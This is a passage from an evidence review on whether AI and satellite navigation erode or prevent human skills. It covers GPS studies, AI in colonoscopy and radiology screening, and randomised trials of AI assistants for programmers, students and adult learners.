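In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. They could do this by remembering where the path was relative to the landmarks, or by memorising a move, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants who had learned the layout could still find the objects, but anyone relying on memorised turns would often choose the wrong path.

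Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use relied less on the layout, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of a second maze. But these relationships were weak. The strongest correlation with lifetime hours was −.26, so lifetime hours accounted for about 7% of the differences between drivers on that measure. The researchers compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation, and 9 of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so there is probably some real relationship.

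About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests. The correlation was −.52 for drawing a map and −.68 for the second round of the test with re-paired paths, though the latter could plausibly be anywhere between −.91 and −.10. In the first round of the same test, the correlation was practically zero. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so small a group.

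### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

People who get lost easily may use GPS more, in which case heavy users would be worse navigators even if GPS did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking the drivers to rate their own sense of direction. Heavy users didn't rate theirs lower, so the researchers concluded that these drivers were not using GPS to compensate for a poor one, and that GPS had probably caused the decline.

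The weakness in this argument is that the drivers' ratings were a poor guide to how well they navigated. In one maze, the ratings had no significant relationship with any of the results. In the other, drivers who rated their sense of direction higher learned faster but then made more errors when the paths were re-paired. If people don't know how good they are, their ratings can't show whether the weaker navigators used GPS more. Drivers who said they felt dependent on GPS, as opposed to those who simply used it a lot, did rate their sense of direction much lower.

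The retest is better evidence about cause because it measures decline from each person's own starting point, so someone who has always been bad at navigating would not count as having declined. But something else could both increase a person's GPS use and make them worse at the mazes, such as a new job that leaves them less time to explore. Their navigation could also have worsened first during those three years and led them to use GPS more.

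The 2025 study *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found almost the opposite pattern. Drivers who used GPS more had less confidence in their sense of direction, but they navigated no worse on objective tests. The researchers suggest that confidence rather than ability may determine who uses GPS. They also note that these drivers may have learned to navigate before GPS was common. If so, GPS may do more harm to people who never learned to navigate without it (never-skilling) than to those who did (deskilling).

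*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. People who used GPS more tended to have poorer knowledge of the environment (correlation −.18, 95% confidence interval −.28 to −.08) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−.25, −.39 to −.12). For wayfinding, which means choosing and following a route, the correlation was .07 (−.28 to .41), so we can't tell whether GPS use helps or harms it. The researchers judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

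The results on knowledge of the environment depended on how researchers studied it. In five studies that asked people how much they used GPS, heavier users always knew less. Of six experiments in which people navigated with or without GPS, two found that the GPS group learned less, two found that it learned more, and two found no difference. We would expect this pattern if poor navigators choose to use GPS more, or if GPS use causes harm that builds up over years, which an experiment lasting an afternoon would miss.

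Both could be true of the same person, since someone with a poor sense of direction may rely on GPS, get less practice, and become even worse. Measuring how much GPS contributes would take the same kind of year-long randomised experiment that is missing for pilots. Until someone runs one, the claim that GPS weakens people's general ability to navigate is plausible but unproven.

For most drivers, such a loss would be only a nuisance, because they can ask for directions or buy a map. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the more serious case of Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. A traveller there who relies too heavily on GPS may die if it breaks down.

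### What a control group would add

Earlier results for the same endoscopists and drivers help us tell whether they lost a skill or never had it. To find out what caused a change, we also need to compare them with people who didn't use AI or satellite navigation over the same period.

Suppose researchers had also followed four Polish clinics that never introduced AI, and the detection rate in those clinics had fallen by four percentage points over the same winter. AI would then explain only about two of the six points, and the rest would be due to the suspension of screening or some other change. If the rate in those clinics had stayed the same, the case against AI would be much stronger. Neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese researchers had a group of doctors who never used AI.

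Such a comparison is feasible. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which compared 269 endoscopists at 42 facilities randomly selected to receive AI with 547 endoscopists at 97 control facilities. AI raised adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level while they were using it. If the facilities with AI switched it off for a month, researchers could compare their unaided doctors with those who had never had it. This test would be harder to run than one in radiology, where researchers can show a doctor the same scan with and without AI, but it would measure performance on real patients.

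### How fast a lost skill returns

None of these researchers measured how quickly people regain lost skill. The Norwegian study comes closest, because its doctors went back to working without AI. On average, the experienced doctors' colonoscopies in this last period took place about four months after those with AI. If they had lost any skill, they might have regained it by then, but the researchers combined all the results from the period, so we can't tell whether the doctors did worse in the first few weeks. To measure recovery, researchers would first have to establish a clear loss of skill, then take the tool away and test people every week.

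The speed of recovery may matter more than the size of the loss. Suppose the AI fails at a clinic that does 50 colonoscopies a week, and the share of patients in whom its doctors find adenomas falls by six percentage points, as in Poland. The doctors will miss adenomas in about three more patients if they are back to normal after a week, and in about 78 more if the full loss lasts for half a year.

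## Radiology: reader experiments and screening trials

Most studies of AI in radiology measure how well radiologists do while the AI is running, not whether they keep their skill when a machine helps them. Radiology seems especially well suited to studying skill loss, because researchers can give the same scan to several radiologists, with and without AI, and often learn from a biopsy or a later scan who was right.

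### Ways of dividing the reading

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and if the two disagree, colleagues may discuss the case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers the German programme, reports that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. AI can take over part of this work in several ways.

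| Arrangement | What the AI does | What radiologists still practise |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader, answer visible at once | Marks suspicious spots or rates each scan | Judging the AI's answer, and searching if they choose to |
| Second reader, answer hidden at first | Shows its answer after the radiologist has recorded a judgement | Searching and deciding on every scan |
| Sorting by risk | Determines how many radiologists read each scan | Reading all kinds of scans, but fewer of them |
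| Clearing normal scans | Reports low-risk scans as normal by itself | Reading only the remaining scans |

AI can also be a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading and gave the radiologists as much practice as before, but it didn't reduce the number of mammograms they had to read.

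Hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has decided also gives the hospital a record of unaided judgements, which it can compare with later diagnoses to see whether anyone's skill is fading. This probably makes it the best arrangement for taking back control, provided that radiologists don't search less carefully because they know a second opinion is coming. The cancer specialists whom Ehsan and colleagues followed did put less work into their plans once they had AI.

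### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on sorting by risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

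*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The figures for cancers found and workload come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
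| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are an important check on the detection rate, which a programme could raise just by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have done harm. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below a 20% rise, so the result narrowly rules out an unacceptable increase, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

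AI may help less in other settings. In the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI, according to *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists.

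A clinic that adopts the Swedish arrangement may find it hard to go back. If workload means the number of readings, a fall of 44.2% leaves about 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2. A clinic that screens 500 women a week would then need 558 readings instead of 1,000. If it cut its staff to match and the AI failed, it would have to read most mammograms only once, missing some cancers that a second reader would have caught, or postpone screening for 221 of the 500 women. A delay of a week or two would probably do little harm, but an outage of several months would be serious even if the radiologists had kept all their skill.

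### Lung scans in routine use

Hospitals have less time to find a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read while a hospital system gradually introduced AI to detect such clots. The number of scans rose by 16%, but diagnosis did not slow and patient mortality did not change.

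The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The hospitals would then have had fewer radiologists with recent practice if the AI failed, although those who still read the scans were getting more practice than before.

Radiologists also disagreed with the AI less over time. They initially rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

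Some evidence favours the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice. In 54% of the later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. However, treatment could have dissolved the clot in the meantime, and doctors don't choose at random whom to scan again.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. A manager couldn't tell from these figures who can work without the AI, because a radiologist who always agrees with it may have examined every scan thoroughly or hardly looked.

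### Wrong advice given to experts

Researchers can test whether radiologists check an AI's advice by giving them wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

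| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

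These percentages probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic. A wrong rating is not necessarily a missed cancer, the readings had no consequences for patients, and real systems make far fewer errors. If the AI were wrong about only 1% of mammograms, inexperienced radiologists who behaved as they did here would rate 79% correctly. But if a software fault made it wrong about half of them, they would get only 50% right until they noticed. Automation bias may therefore do little harm for years, then a great deal if the AI starts failing and nobody notices.

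Because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 without one. A more recent study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, made this comparison by having ten British screening readers examine 60 mammograms with and without AI. The set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six).

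AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in eye-tracking data, readers looked less at the cancers when the AI had not marked them. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as an all-clear. They still had the skill to find these cancers, because they found most of them when the AI was off. Automation bias can therefore make a radiologist perform worse with a faulty AI than with none. Noticing the fault and switching the AI off may be enough to correct this, whereas deskilling would remain after the AI was off.

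A trusted human can mislead people in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This is a reason to keep any second opinion hidden until the first reader has decided.

### When two opinions are worse than one

Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess old chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both.

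The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

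Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the disease, which it also does four times as often in patients who have it. If the AI is reacting to something that the radiologist can't see and that is unrelated to the shadow, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if it is reacting to the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the probability stays at 31%.

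A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI only half the proper weight multiplies the odds by two, the square root of four, and gets odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. If doctors treat anyone whose probability is above 40%, this patient gets treatment that the evidence doesn't justify. Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist do worse than with no AI, but Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone can't, because it only loses some of the benefit.

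They then calculated the best way to handle each case, considering both accuracy and the cost of the radiologist's time. For most patients, it was best to let either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide. Having a radiologist decide with the AI's help was rarely the best option. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach for mammograms, in which the AI decides when it is certain and radiologists read the rest.

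This finding is encouraging for people's ability to take back control, because radiologists who read their share of the cases without AI keep practising the whole task. But like the productivity rule, the calculation leaves out any effect on later skill. Following it could send all cases of a certain kind to the AI, leaving radiologists no practice on them.

The case for splitting is also weaker for radiologists who have worked with an AI for years. The experiment tested radiologists with an AI that was probably new to them, and the fall in rejections that Goldsmith-Pinkham observed suggests that people's use of AI changes a lot over two years. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks, and sharing the work gave good results. It seems reasonable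 to split cases where a trial has shown that radiologists add nothing to the AI's answer, but not to assume this is true everywhere.

### Learning from fewer normal scans

When AI takes some of the cases, it changes the mix that radiologists learn from. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists did not read the two-thirds of mammograms that AI rated low risk. If 6 in 1,000 women have a detectable cancer and the AI rates none of those 6 low risk, radiologists would find 6 cancers among the 333 mammograms they still read, or 18 per 1,000.

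Sorting by risk has a milder effect. In Norwegian data, the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. If we apply this share to the Swedish figures, double reading the mammograms of 1,000 women would involve about 1,987 readings without a detected cancer and 12.8 with one. With AI, these numbers would fall to about 1,104 and 12.0, so radiologists as a group would lose 44% of their practice on normal scans but only 6% on cancers.

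This could improve their skill. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't keep watching effectively when little happens. A radiologist who sees three times as many cancers per 1,000 scans may stay more alert and get more useful feedback. If staff numbers fall along with the workload, each remaining radiologist will also see more cancers in a year, though there will be fewer radiologists to call on.

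The disadvantages appear when the AI is gone. Radiologists used to seeing 18 cancers per 1,000 mammograms would suddenly see 6 per 1,000, and might recall too many healthy women until they adjusted. They would also have three times as many mammograms to read. Beginners may be affected more, because they have to learn how much healthy breasts vary before they can recognise a subtle cancer. A hospital could teach them this with old mammograms.

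Clearing scans automatically also makes the AI's failures harder to discover. If the AI starts clearing scans that show cancer, no radiologist sees them, and the clinic may not learn of the problem until women develop symptoms. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans would warn the clinic earlier and give the radiologists some practice on normal cases.

### Three radiologists who stopped using AI

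Almost none of this evidence shows whether radiologists' unaided skill lasts. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung. They stopped using AI and reread 980 chest scans they had first read before they had it, then read the same scans again after three months without it.

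They reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans originally, 26.5% just after they stopped using the AI, and 43.2% three months later. The changes mainly involved nodules of 5 mm or less. This looks like a loss of skill followed by a full recovery, which fits Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that endoscopists might regain lost skill after a period without AI.

However, nobody established which nodules were real, so some of the fall that Wu and colleagues observed might be a fall in false alarms. A radiologist can report more nodules by raising more false alarms. When the hospital described in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* introduced AI, its detection rate rose from 39.3% to 55.2%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 2.4% to 9.8%.

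The original readings were also part of ordinary clinical work, while the later ones were for research and used the images alone. Comparing the two rereadings is fairer because they took place under the same conditions. The share of scans with a reported nodule rose by 16.7 percentage points from the first rereading to the second. Three months without AI may explain the rise, but the radiologists were also seeing the same scans for a third time. The study included only three radiologists, so the result may not apply to others, however many scans those three read.

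If the effect is real, it matters most for short outages. If a hospital's AI went down for a week, its radiologists would be at their worst all week, while a hospital that gave up AI permanently would have a problem for a few months at most. Repeating the study with more radiologists and confirmed diagnoses would help show whether the effect is real.

### Teaching beginners with AI

Trainees might never acquire the skill, but the available trials mostly test AI as a teacher. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 336 Chinese medical students to a 25-minute lesson on diagnosing lung cancer, with or without AI annotations on the example scans. The students then judged whether the nodules in 30 scans were cancerous, and half of each group had AI help. They gained or lost up to 10 points per scan, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

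Among students who took the test without AI, those taught with the annotations scored 22 points higher overall. They did better because they raised fewer false alarms, but they also recognised fewer of the cancers, which may be a bad trade-off in cancer diagnosis. The test measured what students had learned from a single lesson, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials with radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. In one, 12 residents learned to rate breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with AI scored 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a larger, 18-month trial, residents trained with AI diagnosed thyroid nodules more accurately than those with conventional training.

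AI can therefore help teach radiology when someone designs the training for that purpose. But when a hospital uses AI to get through the day's scans, the AI may mark a cancer before the resident has looked for it. None of these trials followed residents through years of such work and then tested them without AI.

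## Randomised trials of AI assistants followed by unaided tests

The Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas after they began using AI, and heavy users of GPS knew less about their surroundings, but the technology may not have caused either result. A randomised trial can show whether AI causes such a loss. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, so the two groups are alike on average in ability, motivation and other traits. They then give everyone the same test without AI. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is very probably the cause.

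The unaided test is as important as the random assignment. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records of what people do with AI don't show what they could do without it. For example, someone who hands in a working program may understand all of it or none of it.

Fan also points out that the trials have randomly assigned access to AI, or to different versions of it, but never how people use it. So if people who ask for answers learn less than people who ask for explanations, the cause could be what they ask for or other differences between the two groups.

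Most of these trials test skills that participants are still learning. A lower score in the AI group therefore means that its members learned less than the others, which is never-skilling on a small scale. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to test people who already have a skill, let them use AI long enough that the skill could fade, and test them again.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

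In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a trial they ran at the AI company Anthropic with 52 people who regularly program in Python. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One had to print a message every second while other jobs ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones.

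Half of the programmers could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write both programs in full. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used the library.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference. The gap between the averages was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI. The estimate is rough because the trial had so few participants, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

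The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI did help the slowest people, since everyone who had it completed the second program, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, largely because the others struggled with details of Python unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details to the main trial, which probably removed some of the AI's advantage, so the result is weak evidence that AI doesn't speed up such work in general.

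The groups differed most on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall result. They plausibly attribute the difference to the errors people ran into while working, which numbered three for the typical programmer without AI and one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to understand it better to fix them. This is worrying for taking back control, because engineers will often take over an AI's code when it contains a fault.

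Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
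| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took about as long as the group without AI, which averaged 23 minutes, so understanding the library didn't slow them down. Those who had the AI write everything finished three and a half minutes sooner. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, which suggests that people learn by working something out rather than by typing it.

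But each row covers two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who asked good questions about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The trial is good evidence that access to the AI reduced learning, but only suggestive evidence that asking for explanations would have prevented this.

The Trio trial tests never-skilling, even though the participants were experienced, because Trio was new to all of them. Their general skill in Python had no time to fade. An organisation therefore can't assume that senior engineers are safe from never-skilling, which can happen whenever they start using a new tool.

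### School students with an ordinary and a guarded tutor

A larger trial tested whether a differently designed AI could avoid the loss. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that the students attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

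During practice, one group used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice score compared with textbooks only | Exam score compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

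A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were very successful. Asking the students would not have corrected this impression because, according to Dolan, those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the students with textbooks, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had learned more. The drivers in the Macquarie experiment misjudged themselves in much the same way.

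The trial is less clear about why GPT Tutor did better, because it differed from GPT Base in two ways. It gave hints, and it had the correct solution to each problem. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and most of its users asked it for answers. Some of them may have done badly in the exam because they copied faulty methods, not because they skipped the thinking. A more accurate AI might do less harm, or students might rely on it even more.

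This trial also tests never-skilling, because the students were still learning the material. Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on their own than students with a textbook, so the tool at best kept them from learning less.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked through 5 to 12 problems with or without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of how readily people gave up. They had given the assistant the correct solutions, so wrong answers from the AI can't explain the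 results.

People with AI solved significantly more of the fraction problems in the first part, but on the unaided test that followed they did worse than people who had never had it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
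| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

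The effect was less than half as large in the second experiment, which used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. This experiment also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared at the same moment as the AI, to control for any effect of the change of screen. The remaining effect was small. With three problems per person, the AI group solved about one fewer problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

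Giving up explains only part of the result, although the paper's title emphasises persistence. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest comes from problems they tried and got wrong.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group, which had no AI. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had similar scores on the opening test. However, the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%, and AI help can't explain their higher score. More likely, people who were good at fractions didn't bother with the AI, and the opening test, with only three easy problems, was too crude to reveal this.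 Differences in existing skill probably also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

These experiments don't clearly show either never-skilling or deskilling, since most adults learned fractions at school and wouldn't forget them in ten minutes. The people without AI had warmed up by solving a series of similar problems, while many of those with AI had not. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. If so, AI can reduce effort within minutes, which makes it more plausible that the Polish endoscopists were trying less hard when their AI was off. But participants earned the same whether they solved the problems or skipped them, and a doctor or engineer has much stronger reasons to keep trying.

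### When access to AI improves learning

One careful trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Staff supervised the sessions in person, and all the students then took a short multiple-choice test without help.

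Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on a new test. The AI hardly improved their essays while they had it, but when everyone wrote another essay a week later without AI, theirs were modestly better in style and kept somewhat closer to the question. This essay result is the reverse of the Turkish one.

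The main reason may be what students did with the time AI saved them. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They knew a test was coming and that their performance affected their pay, and the essay was only part of the task. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. Most workplaces are more like Shen and Tamkin's study, because an employee who finishes early usually gets another task instead of time to study.

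The tests also measured different things. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but finding a fault in a program takes practice. AI may therefore be better at teaching people about a subject than at preserving their ability to do a job.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 23 studies of programming and also found mixed results. AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). Its average effect on learning was 0.14 standard deviations (−0.18 to 0.47), so it could be a small loss or a moderate gain. The loss that Shen and Tamkin measured is well outside this range. Their result may be unusual, or the effect may differ greatly between ways of using AI.

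These trials make it likely that people can fail to learn a skill when AI does the work. None of them tested whether experts lose skills they already have, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found only thin and contested field evidence that they do. People who have practised a skill for twenty years may well be more resistant than learners.

### Telling people how much they delegate

If the harm comes mainly from asking for complete answers, an assistant could discourage people from doing so without refusing to help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 704 British adults. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. The assistant gave only guidance by default, but provided the full answer to anyone who asked.

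After every practice problem, some participants received a short feedback message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for guidance or nothing, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

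| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback about halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). People with feedback solved about 5 or 6 percentage points more of the test than people with AI but no feedback, or about a third of a problem out of six. The points scheme had no significant effect on either outcome.

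This evidence is promising but weak. Both effects of the feedback are significant at the usual 5% level only because Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which they had planned in advance. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the improvement in test scores.

There may also have been little harm to repair, because people with AI alone did not do significantly worse in the test than people without it, though the uncertainty is large enough to allow for a substantial loss. Maier and colleagues think their assistant may have done less damage because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. Making people ask may be a useful safeguard in itself, but the trial can't confirm this because no group had an assistant that gave answers automatically.

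The points scheme may have failed because it discouraged people from using the assistant rather than from asking it for full answers. They used it on fewer problems, but full answers still made up 63% of the help they asked for, compared with 51% among those who received only feedback. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when there was less to deter them, but how well they learned the skill depended less on how often they asked than on how much they still reasoned for themselves. An employer who limits the number of AI requests could therefore save money on AI without preserving much of their employees' skill.

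People who were given feedback also kept the benefit of the AI during practice. They got 79% of the practice problems right, compared with 68% for people without AI, and the two groups did about equally well in the test. If this result holds in real jobs, an employer could get much of the extra output without the loss of learning. But the practice again lasted only a few minutes, and people who think twice about the feedback at first may have stopped reading it after a month.

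### Steering learners to situations they can almost handle

Chatbot users have time to decide how much help they want, but someone learning to drive or fly does not, because the machine can correct their steering before they notice a mistake. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for this kind of task, designed to teach people while keeping them safe.

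Ordinary shared control blends the learner's actions with those of an expert system. In the experiments, the expert's actions had a weight of 0.8 and the learner's 0.2. The car takes the bend well, but the learner can't tell whose steering was responsible.

The new method first estimates how much a learner could gain from each situation, such as entering a particular bend at a particular speed. It uses this difference:

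learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

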